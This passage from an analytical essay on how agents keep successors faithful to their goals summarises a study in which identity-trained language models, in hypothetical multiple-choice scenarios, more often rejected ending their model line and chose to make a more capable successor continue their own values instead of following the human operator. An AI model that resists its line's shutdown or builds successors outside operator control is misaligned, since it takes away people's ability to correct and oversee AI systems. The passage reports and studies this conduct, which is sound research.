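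Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, let models choose their successors' values in hypothetical scenarios, which none of the models above could do. They first trained five language models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that "I" meant its goal, so any system with the same goal was also itself. Another learned that "I" meant its whole family of models, including later ones, and that changing one member left it unchanged.

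The family versions resemble agents that are content with any successor, at least within their own line. They were 27 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to end the line. But they were 17 to 35 points less likely to reject other changes, such as replacing their goal. The goal versions were 8 points more likely to reject a new goal.

The models also chose how to set up a more capable successor. The original models chose to make it follow the human operator 96% of the time. The family versions chose to make it a continuation of themselves 48% of the time, and the goal versions did so 44% of the time. All of these were multiple-choice answers, and no model built anything. They suggest that training on 1,200 short exchanges about identity can change which kind of successor a model says it would accept, but not that the model would give anything up to get one.

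### Who escapes the cost

Wanting resources for their own sake doesn't remove an agent's need to keep its successors faithful to its goal. A miser that wants its hoard to outlast it needs successors who won't spend it, so it has to check them much as the Eudaimonians check theirs. An expander needs successors that will go on expanding. An agent that cares what happens after its death can ignore its successors' goals only if it values their influence whatever they want, and such an agent need not want resources for their own sake. A Eudaimonian that didn't care what happened after its death would also avoid using the 2% that goes to checks.

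Expanders may still find checking easier. A probe that stops wanting to expand will fall behind, and the others can replace it at the frontier, so an expander has less checking to do itself. It can also learn a good deal from how fast its successors grow, whereas the Eudaimonians have to test for a desire that a probe may not act on for billions of years.

Even an agent that is content with any successor may need some checks, because successors with new values may stop competing. In the first example, 5% of the careless agent's successors changed their values in each generation but kept growing. If the same share of all its line's successors instead changed and then stopped growing at once, the line would grow more slowly than the careful agent's, which loses only 2%. The two lines would grow equally fast if two in five of the changed successors stopped, since

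2/5 × 5% = 2%

Carelessness is also not certain to pass from one generation to the next. Suppose that all the changed successors keep competing, but one in five cares enough about its new end to start checking its own successors. In each generation, 1% of the careless agents' successors then become careful. In the long run, careful agents will hold half of all resources. At that point, newcomers offset half of the 2% that careful agents spend on checks, and careless agents lose 1% to the careful group, so both groups grow at the same rate. But the careful agents would be guarding many different ends, and few of them might be guarding happy lives.
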